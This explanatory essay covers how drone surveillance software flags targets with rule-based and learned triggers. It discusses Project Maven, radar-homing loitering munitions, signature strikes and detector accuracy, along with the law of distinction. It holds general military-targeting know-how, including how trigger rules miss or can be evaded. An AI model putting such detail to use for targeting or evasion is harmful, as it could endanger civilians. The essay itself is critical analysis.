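# Rule-based and learned triggers in drone surveillance and targeting

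## From drone sensors to a flagged target

Military drones are aircraft with no crew on board. Armed forces use them mainly to watch places and people, often for many hours at a time, and some drones also carry missiles. Drones collect more video, imagery and signals than people can go through, so armed forces use software to pick out the parts a person should look at. The software does this with a trigger, which is a condition that makes the system act when the sensor data meet it. The system usually alerts a person, but in some weapons it starts an attack.

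A rule-based trigger uses a condition that people write, such as "a vehicle enters this area at night", while a learned trigger uses one that a computer model works out from examples. The two go wrong in different ways, and much of the dispute over AI in targeting is about which one a military should trust for each job.

### What drones collect

Surveillance drones rely mainly on full-motion video, which is ordinary video of a small area, such as a house and the road beside it. Allen (2017), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, compared the view from three common American drones, the small ScanEagle and the larger Gray Eagle and Reaper, to Google Earth. Wide-area motion imagery covers more ground in less detail. An array of cameras photographs a whole town about once or twice a second, and a car appears as a few pixels, so an analyst can follow it from street to street but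 cannot identify the driver. Infrared cameras record heat, so they work at night and show a running engine or a human body against cooler ground. Radar measures the echoes of its own radio pulses, which pass through cloud and dust. Receivers on some drones pick up signals from phones and radios and can locate a handset, but the location does not show who is carrying it.

The video alone was more than analysts could watch. One drone of the kinds Allen described produces many terabytes a day, and before 2017 a team of analysts working around the clock got through only a fraction of it. Nobody looked at most of the rest. The footage was valuable when somebody knew where to look. After a roadside bomb went off in Iraq, for example, analysts could rewind to see who had planted it and where that person had come from. But the daily work was mostly counting cars and people on a screen and typing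 the counts into PowerPoint or Excel. Cameron Stanley, head of the Pentagon's AI office, told Congress in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that analysts had typically spent sixteen-hour days in front of drone feeds, searching for tiny anomalies.

Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then a senior Pentagon intelligence official, said that adding 1,000 analysts was "neither realistic nor feasible", according to Trajectory's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017). Automation also had a poor record. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026) describes the target-recognition software of the 1980s and 1990s as brittle because changes in weather, light or terrain disrupted it. Pierson used to run analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which handles American imagery intelligence.

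### One truck, step by step

Take an invented case. A pickup truck leaves a walled compound at night with a drone overhead. Software goes through the video frame by frame and marks a patch of pixels as an object, typically by drawing a box around it. That is detection. Tracking links the box in one frame to the box in the next, so that the system holds one moving truck and not several hundred separate ones. The link can break, or jump to the wrong vehicle, when the truck passes under trees or alongside another truck. Classification assigns the object to a class, such as "car" or "truck with a mounted gun". A learned model attaches a confidence score to its answer, a number that need not equal the chance that the answer is right. (Many models detect and classify in a single pass, but the two jobs can fail separately.)

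The trigger might be that the score for "truck with a mounted gun" exceeds a threshold someone has set, that the truck has entered an area on a list, or both. The system then flags the truck on an analyst's screen. The analyst looks at the video and decides whether the flag is right, a decision called confirmation.

Once armed forces have confirmed what an object is, they follow a separate procedure to decide whether they may attack it and whether they should. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes the NATO version. Staff nominate the object as a candidate target and check how accurate and current the intelligence on it is. A validation review then determines whether the object is a lawful military objective and whether the rules of engagement allow an attack. Planners rank the validated targets, choose weapons and assess the expected harm to civilians. Approved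 targets go onto a final list for the units that will carry out the strikes. Before firing, the crew checks that the object in front of them is the one on the list, a step that doctrine calls positive identification.

A moving truck rarely goes through the full targeting cycle. For targets that turn up too late for it, NATO uses "dynamic targeting", in which staff apply the same criteria faster and less formally. According to American doctrine quoted by Sari, staff may know such targets in less detail when the strike comes.

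Software now helps at every stage, though Sari finds no existing system that automates the whole sequence. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) recounts Stanley's public demonstration in March 2026 of the Maven Smart System, the US military's main targeting software. Three mouse clicks turned an object on the display into a detection, which moved into a workflow. The software then proposed courses of action and helped pick the aircraft or other asset best placed to strike. Yellow outlines on the screen mark potential targets, and blue ones mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026).

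### Alerting a person or starting an attack

A target profile is the pattern of sensor readings that a system treats as representing a kind of target. For the truck, it might combine a certain length, a warm engine and a long thin shape on the cargo bed. Because a profile represents a kind of thing rather than a particular one, a farmer's pickup with a length of pipe in the back may also fit it.

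People write out the profile for a rule-based trigger, while a learned trigger gets it from training, which works roughly as follows. People draw boxes around the objects in thousands of images and name each one. The model starts as a large set of numerical weights with arbitrary values. It computes a score for each class in an image, and a training program measures how far those scores are from the human labels, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The program repeats this over the whole collection many times. Engineers then freeze the weights, and the model can score images that nobody has labelled. The model contains no written definition of a truck, so the examples matter a great deal. Allen reports that the first American effort on drone video needed more than 150,000 hand-labelled images, because the same object looks different from another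 height or angle, at another resolution or in a crowd. Pierson stresses negative examples, meaning images without the target, which often matter as much as images that contain it.

The same profile can be used in a decision-support system or an autonomous weapon. In a decision-support system, a match produces a flag or a recommendation, and a person decides what to do about it. Sari's test is that at least one human decision comes between the output and any use of force. The Pentagon's directive, which Sari quotes, defines an autonomous weapon as a system that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". It also has an intermediate category, the semi-autonomous weapon, which engages only targets that an operator has selected. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on warships, has searched for, tracked and fired at incoming missiles without operator input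 since 1980, but it operates where there are few civilians, and missiles are hard to confuse with civilian vehicles.

The difference matters most when the trigger is wrong. An analyst who notices a bad flag in a decision-support system loses some time, but an autonomous weapon has no analyst to notice it. Even in a decision-support system the analyst may not notice, and Sari observes that some systems leave the operator little to do except confirm. In *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), a former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that software proposing targets for people to review is fundamentally different from a platform that a military uses to command the strikes themselves, and that Maven could move from the first role to the second. Palantir, which builds Maven, says that humans remain responsible for selecting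 and approving targets, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026).

### The duty of distinction

The law of armed conflict requires the parties to a war to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct their attacks only against combatants and military objectives. Article 48 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out this duty of distinction. The United States never ratified the treaty, but the duty binds it as customary law.

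Article 57 also requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. A flag can help with this, but a vision model assigns labels such as "truck" and "person" based on how something looks, while the legal category "combatant" depends on what someone does or belongs to. Allen anticipated this difficulty in 2017, noting that little is at stake when software counts cars, but that the military can also use drone data to judge whether a person is taking a direct part in hostilities and may therefore be attacked.

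With a decision-support system, it is clear that people must verify the target before the strike. With an autonomous weapon, the operator chooses a category of target and launches the weapon, which later finds a particular member of that category. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the operator must complete the verification before launch. Sari disagrees, arguing that the duty applies to the actual person or object under attack, so nobody can fully discharge it while that person or object is still unknown. His reading seems closer to the text, since it is hard to verify a particular target before it has been found. But it also has the uncomfortable consequence that part of a legal precaution depends on what the machine does after launch.

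### Project Maven

Project Maven brought learned triggers into American drone surveillance. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, founded it on 26 April 2017 with a memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). Its first task was limited to providing software to detect and classify objects in drone video and alert analysts to them, in support of the campaign against the Islamic State. Colonel Drew Cukor, who led the work, listed 38 classes of object as the immediate focus and hoped that one analyst would eventually do the work of two or three. He also said that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon", according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End* (2017). The first algorithms reached analysts on real missions in December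 2017.

Google was Project Maven's original AI contractor. According to an AFP explainer in Newsmax, more than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter against the work in 2018, and the company let the contract lapse. Palantir later became the main contractor. Katrina Manson, who wrote a book on the programme, told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that Cukor wanted to bypass the intelligence agencies and deliver AI straight to the people running operations. The Maven Smart System does this, and what began as an aid for watching video is now a shared map of the battlefield on which staff also plan strikes.

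From around 2022, the NGA and the Pentagon's AI office split most of the responsibility for Maven. On 9 March 2026, Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, ordered the AI office to take over the NGA's oversight of Maven and the Army to handle future contracting. He also ordered that Maven become a program of record, with its own budget line, by the end of September 2026. The Pentagon's contract with Palantir began at $480 million in 2024 and now has a ceiling of nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. The government owns the platform and its data, and the contractor operates it, according to Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*.

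Use of Maven has spread quickly. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that every US combatant command had the system by March 2026. According to a Pentagon official, the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). On 1 October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands, after earlier licences had covered only some. NATO and Ukraine also use Maven, and on 27 November Poland signed a five-year contract worth about $300 million, according to Calea Europeană's *Ar fi stupid să nu-l folosim* (2026). Poland wants the software to support military decision-making (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*).

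Drone video is now one input among many. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Manson counts more than 179 data feeds, including satellite imagery, radar, intercepted signals, troop records and supply data. Officials told Terrill that the system also processes about 6 million pages of text a day (*US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, 2026). Language models, including Anthropic's Claude, help process this material. The Pentagon fell out with Anthropic in early 2026 over limits on military use and began looking at replacements.

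It is unclear how many targets Maven can process. Manson puts the figure at around 1,000 a day before the Pentagon added language models and 5,000 a day afterwards. According to Tom's Hardware, the director of the NGA claimed 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, which would be 24,000 over a full day. The two are presumably counting different things, and neither account defines what processing a target involves.

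Terrill reports that US forces hit more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of their campaign against Iran, which began in February 2026. At the conference Harper covered, Stanley gave a total of 13,000 over 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. If Manson's later figure is right, Maven could process roughly fifteen times that many targets a day, so the software probably didn't limit the pace of the strikes. These totals don't show how many of the targets were correctly identified.

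## Triggers written as rules

Whether software picks out the right truck depends first on the condition it tests. In a rule-based trigger people have written that condition down, usually by joining several smaller ones with AND, OR and NOT. An analyst who worries about roadside bombs might write:

*vehicle stops on the road AND for over ten minutes AND at night AND a person digs*

A rule that joins conditions with AND flags something only when all of them hold, while a rule that uses OR needs only one. NOT excludes cases, such as police vehicles. Some rules have only one condition. In *Increasing complexity*, a study for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, Kayser and Pletsch (2023) give the example of a landmine that goes off under a force of more than 10 kilograms. They also cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who points out that a digital thermostat runs on two rules and asks whether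 it would become AI with 17 rules or with 20.

### Digging beside the road

Here is the bomb rule applied to some invented cases.

| Who is there | Stops on the road | Over ten minutes | At night | Person digs | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb-layer who parks and digs | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Bomb-layer whom a motorbike drops off | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Farmer clearing an irrigation channel after dark | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
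| Road crew working by day | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Road crew working at night to avoid the heat | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The rule misses one of the two bomb-layers and flags a farmer and a road crew. The analyst can try to repair it. Without the ten-minute condition, the rule would catch the man from the motorbike, but it would also flag anyone who stops at night to dig a wheel out of the sand. Without "at night", it would catch bomb-layers who work by day, along with daytime road crews. Adding "AND NOT beside an irrigation channel" would spare the farmer, but a bomb-layer who learned of the exception could dig there without triggering the rule.

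Adding an AND condition to a rule can only remove flags, and adding an OR condition can only add them, so most repairs reduce false positives but increase misses, or the reverse. To avoid this trade-off, the analyst needs a condition that fits people planting bombs and hardly anyone else, such as the presence of a wire running from a hole to a hiding place, but the camera may not show the wire.

The rule also does not require any connection between the person digging and the vehicle. If a truck breaks down on the road at night for 15 minutes, next to a field where somebody is digging, all four conditions hold. A careful author would add a requirement that the person got out of the vehicle and dug within a few metres of it. This makes the rule longer and gives the software more chances to make a mistake.

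A rule can be clear without being good. It is clear if two people with the same facts would apply it in the same way, and good if it flags most of the real targets and little else. The landmine's 10-kilogram rule is about as clear as a rule can be, but it is terrible because most two-year-old children weigh more than that. Brookings, a Washington think tank, points out that an international treaty bans mines set off by a person's presence, partly because they cannot distinguish civilians from combatants. Clarity is still useful because people can read a clear rule and object to it before anyone relies on it, but that doesn't settle whether written rules should be required.

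### Weapons that home on a radar

Some rules test for a physical signal that only a narrow class of objects gives off, such as radar emissions. The Harpy is a loitering munition, a drone that carries a warhead, circles over an area and dives into its target, in this case a radar. IAI's *HARPY* (2025), a brochure from the Israeli manufacturer, describes it as a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system" that crews can launch without knowing where the target is. It is an autonomous weapon in the full sense because nobody approves the particular radar it hits.

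The Harpy's seeker is passive, meaning that it detects a radar's pulses but sends out none of its own. Broadly, a seeker of this type measures a signal's frequency, the length of its pulses and the gaps between them, then compares these with the values its makers stored for enemy radars. If they match, it finds the signal's direction and steers that way. Seekers like this need no human involvement, according to INSS (2025), an Israeli security research institute.

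This rule is clear and fairly good as rules go. The numbers come straight from an instrument, and an air-defence radar has to transmit to do its job. Airports and ships have radars too, but a receiver can usually tell their pulses apart. The crew can evade the rule by switching the radar off, but a silent radar is little use for tracking aircraft, and as Kayser and Pletsch note, an autonomous weapon can attack as soon as the crew switches it on again.

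The rule is weak because it has no condition about the target's surroundings. A family may live next to the radar, and an operator who launched the weapon without knowing where the radar was cannot have checked. According to Kayser and Pletsch, older automatic weapons such as the Phalanx gun caused fewer legal worries because they stay in one place, their operators are close enough to switch them off, and their target profiles are simple. The Harpy has a simple target profile but neither of the other safeguards. PAX therefore wants operators to limit the area and the time in which such a weapon can attack.

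Most loitering munitions appear to have a person approve the attack, often over a video link. The Mini Harpy, which has a camera as well as a radar seeker, worked this way in 2023, although its maker also advertised a fully autonomous mode. According to The War Zone, US Special Operations Command wants seekers that home on radio emissions and are small enough for portable munitions, for use against electronic-warfare equipment as well as radars. A rule about emissions becomes harder to get right as the list of target emitters grows, because civilians, who own no air-defence radars, own many other transmitters.

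### Lines and areas on drone video

Other rules test where something is and how it moves. Suppose an analyst draws a line across a track that leads to a border post. The software follows each vehicle from frame to frame and uses the drone's position and camera angle to convert the vehicle's place in the picture into map coordinates. Then it checks whether the step from the last position to the new one crosses the line. For an area, it checks whether the new position lies inside the outline. It can also time how long a vehicle stays inside, for a rule such as "stayed for ten minutes", and calculate speed from the distance and time between two positions.

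The geometric calculation almost never fails, but its inputs are sometimes wrong. If the software has the camera angle slightly wrong, the whole map shifts, and a car parked near the line may appear to cross it. If the tracker loses a truck under a tree and picks it up again as a new object, the ten-minute timer restarts.

Alerts on actions are harder. In 2008 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded a programme called VIRAT to let analysts set standing alerts on live drone video for events such as a person entering a building, a car accelerating or a group meeting. Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA’s VIRAT* lists DARPA's targets for the software. In the first phase it was to recognise 75 percent of the chosen events on live video, with no more than 12 false positives an hour. By the third phase it was to reach 95 percent, with no more than 2 false positives an hour.

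Even the final target is less comfortable than it looks. Two false positives an hour is 48 a day from a single drone, so if the real event happens once a day, about one flag in fifty is right. VIRAT also paid for no new tracking methods, and relied on whatever trackers already existed. (Other research systems apply written rules directly to the tracks of vehicles and people.)

### Measuring "carries a weapon"

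DARPA warned bidders that the drone video would be coarse, with each pixel covering 10 centimetres of ground at best and typically 20 to 30. At the typical scale, a rifle a metre long takes up three to five pixels in length and less than one in width, as does a shovel. Newer cameras are sharper, but haze, shadow and a bad angle still hide a lot of detail.

The hard part of applying a rule that includes "carries a weapon" is deciding whether an indistinct shape in the image is a weapon. An analyst or a learned model with a confidence score may make that decision. If a model makes it, the rule contains a learned trigger, and reading the rule will not show how often the model is wrong. This reliance on interpretation is the main limit of written rules. A clock or a radio receiver can settle some conditions almost without error, but digging and carrying need interpretation, and no camera can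 measure whether something is suspicious.

Errors in the parts of a rule also compound. Suppose the software tracks the bomb-layer's truck for the full ten minutes in 80 percent of cases, and recognises digging in 80 percent. If the two failures are unrelated, the software flags a bomb-layer who fits the rule perfectly only 64 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8), even if it makes no other errors.

### Signature strikes

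In American signature strikes, people applied the criteria. The CIA and the military used drones to kill men whose names they did not know, because the men's behaviour fitted a "signature" of militant activity. According to Zenko's *Targeted Killings and Signature Strikes*, the practice began in Pakistan in early 2008, under President Bush. At first operators could strike convoys that looked like those of Qaeda or Taliban leaders on the run, if they judged the risk to civilians low. That summer Bush loosened the standard so much that it was hardly a rule. "If it seemed reasonable, you could hit it," one of his officials said.

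ProPublica's *How Does the U.S. Mark Unidentified Men in Pakistan and Yemen* collects the signatures that officials, most of them anonymous, described to reporters between 2008 and January 2013. Some were specific, such as people assembling a car bomb or travelling in or out of a known al-Qaeda compound. Others were much looser, like large groups of armed men or "consorting with known militants". Dennis Blair, a former director of national intelligence, described armed men getting into pickup trucks and heading for the Afghan border. Cameron Munter, a former ambassador to Pakistan, said the definition was "a male between the ages of 20 and 40". Officials said the test for Yemen was stricter and required a sign that an al-Qaeda leader was present or that someone was plotting against Americans.

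Officials mentioned these signatures one at a time and never published the full list, so outsiders cannot tell whether a strike required one of them or several. A rule that required only "armed men in trucks" would cover a great many people in north-west Pakistan, but far fewer if the men also had to be seen leaving a training camp on several days. Officials said they relied on days of drone surveillance and on other sources. One told the *Los Angeles Times* in 2010 that the CIA struck people whose actions over time had made the threat obvious. If so, the real criteria were narrower than the phrases that reached the press.

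### Men of fighting age

The fiercest dispute was over whether a man's age and location were enough to treat him as a combatant. In 2012 the *New York Times* reported, citing several administration officials, that the Obama administration in effect counted all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence after their deaths proved them innocent. Counterterrorism officials defended this as "simple logic", saying that people in an area of known terrorist activity, or in the company of a top Qaeda operative, were "probably up to no good".

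The government later denied having such a rule. ODNI (2016), the office that oversees American intelligence agencies, stated that military-age males may be non-combatants and that not all of those near a target "are deemed to be combatants". This does not fully contradict the newspaper's report, which described what officials assumed about the dead when they had no other information. ODNI said only that age, sex and location did not settle every case.

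Officials used the casualty count to show that the strikes were hitting the right people. The American Society of International Law reports that the government counted 473 strikes outside the main war zones from 2009 to 2015, with 2,372 to 2,581 combatants and 64 to 116 non-combatants killed. By those figures, which also cover strikes on named people, between 2 and 5 percent of the dead were non-combatants. But if officials relied on age and sex both to choose targets and to classify the dead, they would have counted many people killed by mistake as combatants.

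The same assumption goes back further. In November 2002 a CIA drone destroyed a car in Yemen, killing the al-Qaeda planner Abu Ali al-Harithi and five other men. An American analyst had just recognised al-Harithi's voice on an intercepted call. The women in the group had left in a second car, and an official later said the CIA would not have fired otherwise. Zenko counts this as the first signature strike. The term does not quite fit the targeting of al-Harithi, whom the CIA had identified, but it does fit the other men, because the CIA was not sure who they were. One turned out to be an American citizen.

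For years officials defended signature strikes only anonymously. When asked about them in April 2012, John Brennan, Obama's counterterrorism adviser, answered that he had been speaking about strikes on particular individuals. An anonymous official defended signature strikes in 2011 by saying they had killed twice as many "wanted terrorists" as strikes on named people, according to Opinio Juris' *New Article on the Legality of Signature Strikes* (2012). But signature strikes also made up the vast majority of drone attacks, so they could have killed more wanted men even if each strike was less likely to kill one.

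### Which signatures could be enough

An attack can be lawful even if the attacker doesn't know the target's name, and soldiers seldom know the names of the people they shoot at. Under the law of war, the attacker needs sufficient evidence that the person has a fighting role in an armed group or is a civilian taking a direct part in hostilities.

Heller (2013) applied this to signature strikes in *'One Hell of a Killing Machine'*, which is still the usual starting point. Under his test, a strike is lawful only if the signature is legally sufficient to make a person a target and there is enough evidence that this person fits it. In effect, the rule must be legally sound and someone must have measured its conditions properly. UCLA International Institute (2013) reports a lecture in which he discussed some of the fourteen or more signatures that had become public.

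| Signature | Heller's view | What an observer would have to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Transporting weapons | enough | what the cargo is and whom it is for |
| Known al-Qaeda compound | enough, if in military use at the time | who is inside and what they do there |
| "Facilitating" terrorist activity | depends on the act | whether the person brings ammunition to a fight, for example, or only cooks for the fighters |
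| Armed men in trucks in an al-Qaeda-held area | never enough | that they are fighters, which the signature assumes |
| Consorting with known militants | never enough | what the contact was about |
| Military-age males in an area of known terrorist activity | never enough | anything at all about what they do |

Carrying a gun is not enough either, even if it could be detected perfectly, because nearly all men in Yemen carry one.

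Parts of the list are open to argument. Guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross treats transporting weapons as only indirect participation in hostilities, unless it is an integral part of a specific operation. Heller replies that the weapons and the truck are themselves lawful targets, so the driver's death can be permissible collateral damage. That may hold for a truck full of rockets, but it is much harder to apply to a man with two rifles on the back seat, because an attacker must weigh expected civilian harm against the military gain. The list also relies on phrases from news reports, and the real criteria may have differed enough to change his conclusions in either direction.

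Heller's conclusions also assume an armed conflict. Outside armed conflict, human rights law applies, and he found that it would forbid most of the signature strikes that the law of war permits. The United States held that the law of war alone governed all signature strikes.

The evidence was often the weaker point. International law sets no agreed level of certainty for attacking an unknown person. Establishing that a man belongs to an armed group requires following him over time and using intercepted calls and informants. But signature strikes mostly hit lower-ranking men, and agencies were unlikely to make that effort for them. The strikes also took place in areas such as Pakistan's tribal belt, where Heller thought such sources were highly unlikely to exist.

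A rule can also correctly identify militants but fail to detect other people who are with them. In January 2015 an American strike killed an al-Qaeda leader, Ahmad al Farouq, along with two hostages, Warren Weinstein and Giovanni Lo Porto. Englund recounts in *What's Wrong with "Signature Strikes"?* that the government had not known exactly whom it was targeting. The signature had correctly identified a member of al-Qaeda, but a pattern of militant behaviour outside a building does not show whether prisoners are inside.

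### Boats

The United States is again killing people it has not identified, this time at sea. Since September 2025 its forces have attacked boats that they say carry drugs. In the first months they mostly used armed drones. By late October 2026 the strikes had killed at least 240 people in more than 70 attacks, according to *US military says 5 killed by strike on alleged drug boat* (The Korea Times, 2026). A strike on 30 November killed six more (Ceder, 2026, *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist*). The administration says it is in an armed conflict with the cartels. Many legal scholars reject this, and if they are right, no signature could make the strikes lawful under the law of war.

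Pentagon officials used the phrase "target signature" when they briefed Congress in October 2025. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel, told Cohen, Bertrand and colleagues (*‘Enemy KIA’*) that if a vessel "exhibits characteristics a, b, and c", the military presumes that it is running drugs. He added that the government may have more direct evidence that it is not releasing. Representative Sara Jacobs told The Intercept (2025) that the briefers said the military did not need to positively identify the people on board.

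The characteristics are secret. Isacson and Walsh piece together what has come out in *Killing Spree*, a report for WOLA, an advocacy group that opposes the strikes. The *Washington Post* reported that the order requires "reasonable certainty" that the adult males on board are members or affiliates of a listed group. Obama's standard for strikes on al-Qaeda suspects had been "near certainty". Jacobs said briefers told her that an affiliate could be up to "three hops away" from the group, meaning three degrees of separation from an actual member. In June 2026 Senator Tim Kaine said that the military uses three criteria and that evidence of drugs on the boat is not one of them. From what is public, the rule is unclear, because two analysts could easily disagree about who counts as an affiliate.

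Watching for longer does not settle the question either. Analysts became surer that the 11 people on the first boat were ferrying drugs the longer an aircraft followed it, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Hegseth order on first Caribbean boat strike, officials say*. Officials told The Intercept (2026) that officers following the live video could see the men clearly. But the officers could not tell from the video why 11 people were on board. Asked in a classified briefing whether some might have been victims of human trafficking, a senior officer replied, "They could be." People on the Colombian and Ecuadorian coasts told the *New York Times* that smugglers and fishermen often use indistinguishable boats.

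The best available check on the rule comes from the Coast Guard, which stops suspected smuggling boats and searches them. Its acting commandant told Senator Rand Paul that about one in five of the boats stopped over 13 months in 2024 and 2025 had no contraband on board. That figure is only a rough guide to how often the strikes hit the wrong boat, because the military may choose its targets more or less strictly than the Coast Guard does, and some crews may have thrown their cargo overboard before the search. A missile usually destroys the cargo along with the crew, so nobody can calculate the same figure for the strikes themselves.

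## Triggers learned from examples

A rule about trucks works only if the system can first detect trucks, and detection rules are very hard to write by hand. Trucks differ in length, colour and load, and the same truck looks different at noon and at dusk. A learned trigger is trained on labelled examples instead, but nobody can simply inspect the model to see which features it uses.

### From a frame of video to a track

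*LiG-DETR* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a current detector for drone images. Refinements aside, a detector of this kind handles a frame as follows.

1. The software resizes the frame to a fixed size, here 704 by 704 pixels.
2. A neural network turns the frame into a grid of numbers, in which each cell summarises a patch of 16 by 16 pixels. A truck 20 pixels long fills little more than one cell, so much of its shape has gone by this point.
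3. From the grid, the model proposes a large number of candidate boxes and keeps those with the highest scores.
4. For each remaining box, the model adjusts the edges and computes a raw number *z* for every class it knows, such as "car" or "truck". The formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns each *z* into a confidence score between 0 and 1. A *z* of 0 gives 0.5, and a *z* of 2.2 gives 0.9.
5. Duplicates drop out, so that each truck keeps one box.
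6. A separate program, the tracker, links the boxes from one frame to the next.

Detectors produce duplicates because several candidate boxes usually land on the same truck. Older detectors keep the box with the highest score, delete every other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeat this with the remaining boxes. In a tight convoy, this can delete the box around a real truck. Zhang and colleagues' detector is one of a newer family that skips the deletion. During training, the program pairs each real object with exactly one box and counts all the others as background, so the model learns to give the spare boxes low scores.

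The tracker matters because the detector treats every frame as a new picture. If the detector finds the truck in 80 percent of frames, the box is missing from about six frames in every second of ordinary video. Project Maven's first users, in Somalia, had this problem. Manson told Hendrix that the flickering boxes distracted the analysts so much that they soon stopped using the software. A typical tracker uses the truck's last few positions to predict where it will be in the next frame, pairs the prediction with the nearest new box, and continues the track through a few missed frames.

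### Activities and unusual behaviour

A single frame is rarely enough to recognise an activity such as digging, though it may be enough to recognise a truck. In a still image, a man bent over a spade may be digging or resting. Activity models therefore take a sequence of frames as input and learn how the picture changes over time. They need labelled video clips instead of labelled images, and clips of people planting roadside bombs are much scarcer than pictures of trucks.

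IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, began a four-year programme called DIVA in 2017 to detect activities in security camera footage, such as a person carrying something heavy, loading it into a vehicle and driving away. At the time, the agency considered object detection roughly as good as human performance, but activity detection much worse. Its goal was to find 75 percent of activities while raising a false alarm two percent of the time. If that means two percent of the running time, each camera would produce almost half an hour of false alarms a day. DIVA's detectors found more than twice as many activities as a human control group, but the humans were crowdsourced workers, not trained analysts, and a fixed security camera has an easier view than a drone.

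A model of unusual behaviour needs no examples of what it is meant to catch. Engineers train it on ordinary traffic, for instance, until it can predict fairly well where a vehicle will go next. The score is how far the vehicle's actual movement differs from the prediction. This is attractive when attacks are rare, but the score measures only rarity. A wedding convoy or a bus detouring around a broken bridge gets a high score, while a bomb-layer who keeps a farmer's hours gets a low one. Pierson describes a simpler related method, change detection, which compares new imagery with a known baseline, and considers it mature and ready for wide use. But it needs a baseline, and fighting soon changes what is normal in a town.

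### Truck, military truck, fighter

When a system flags a pickup, the flag may mean that something is there, that it is a truck, that it is a military truck, or that its driver is a fighter. All four could appear on an analyst's screen as the same coloured box with a word beside it.

The first two depend mostly on image resolution. A detector can misclassify a heap of rocks, but a sharper image would usually show what it is.

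An image only partly shows whether the truck is military. A mounted gun or missile launcher is visible if the picture is good enough. But armed groups in many countries fight from ordinary Toyota pickups, and armies move food in commercial lorries, so the picture often doesn't show who owns the truck or what it carries. Pierson notes that "tank" or "truck" is specific enough for much analysis, but targeting may require telling a T-72 tank from a T-90, which takes detailed labels that are hard to obtain and keep current. Even then, a model in Ukraine could identify a T-72 correctly without showing whose it is, because both armies have them.

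Whether the driver is a fighter depends on what he does and which organisation he belongs to. Video of him firing a mortar would be strong evidence, but a picture of him at the wheel is almost none. The trouble starts with the training labels. Two people can look at an image and agree that it shows a truck, but to label the driver correctly they would need intercepted calls, informants or some other information from outside the image. If they go by the image alone, the model learns to reproduce their guesses. Worse, a test against the same kind of labels would then report high accuracy, because the model and the testers would share the same mistake. (Models that score people on phone and movement data need true labels just as much.)

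### Maven's record

Maven's first published accuracy figures come from its debut in December 2017, when analysts used it to identify people, cars and types of building in video from ScanEagle drones. According to a Defense One report reprinted by the drone news site UAS Vision, the software was right about 60 percent of the time in the first few days and about 80 percent just over a week later. The team had updated it six times in about eight days. The software had trained on thousands of hours of archived drone video from the Middle East, but General Shanahan said the new location had more scrub and fewer buildings, as well as animals that some of those videos lacked.

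Manson's book describes the software less favourably. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the book, recounts that special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. Their opinion improved somewhat after it detected somebody hiding in bushes during a raid, but more than half of its detections were still wrong. The Economist's review, *Point, click, destroy* (2026), adds that early algorithms labelled clouds as flying school buses and, in Afghanistan the following year, mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings.

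The official 80 percent and the book's "more than half wrong" can both be true if they measure different things. Suppose 100 people and vehicles are in view, and the software labels 80 of them correctly but also labels 100 rocks and bushes as people or vehicles. It has recognised 80 percent of the real objects, but only 80 of its 180 labels are right, a precision of 44 percent. Neither figure came with a definition, so this explanation is only a guess.

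In 2024 Manson reported for Bloomberg that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps, which had tested Maven for targeting, could correctly identify a tank 84 percent of the time. Maven was correct about 60 percent of the time, and as little as 30 percent on a snowy day. The comparison would be more useful with a figure for soldiers in snow, since snow also makes tanks harder for people to see.

Speed and the consequences of each kind of error matter as well as accuracy. Just before one American drone strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into the picture. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected the man in less than a second, according to *Point, click, destroy*. This is a single clip, and one favorable to Maven. Still, a detector that is often wrong may be well worth having for a job like this, because an analyst can dismiss a false alarm at a glance,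 while a miss may lead to the shepherd's death.

False alarms are more of a burden when the search area is large. Long after Maven reached Ukraine, it still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometre. At that rate, a search of an area 20 kilometres on each side would produce 4,000.

### Small objects, bad light and new words

Armed forces publish few test results, so the best recent evidence comes from civilian research. Much of it uses VisDrone, a public collection of drone images from 14 Chinese cities. Objects in the images are labelled with ten classes, such as pedestrians, cars, trucks and tricycles, none of them military. According to *DroneScan-YOLO* (2026), 68 percent of the labelled objects are smaller than 32 by 32 pixels.

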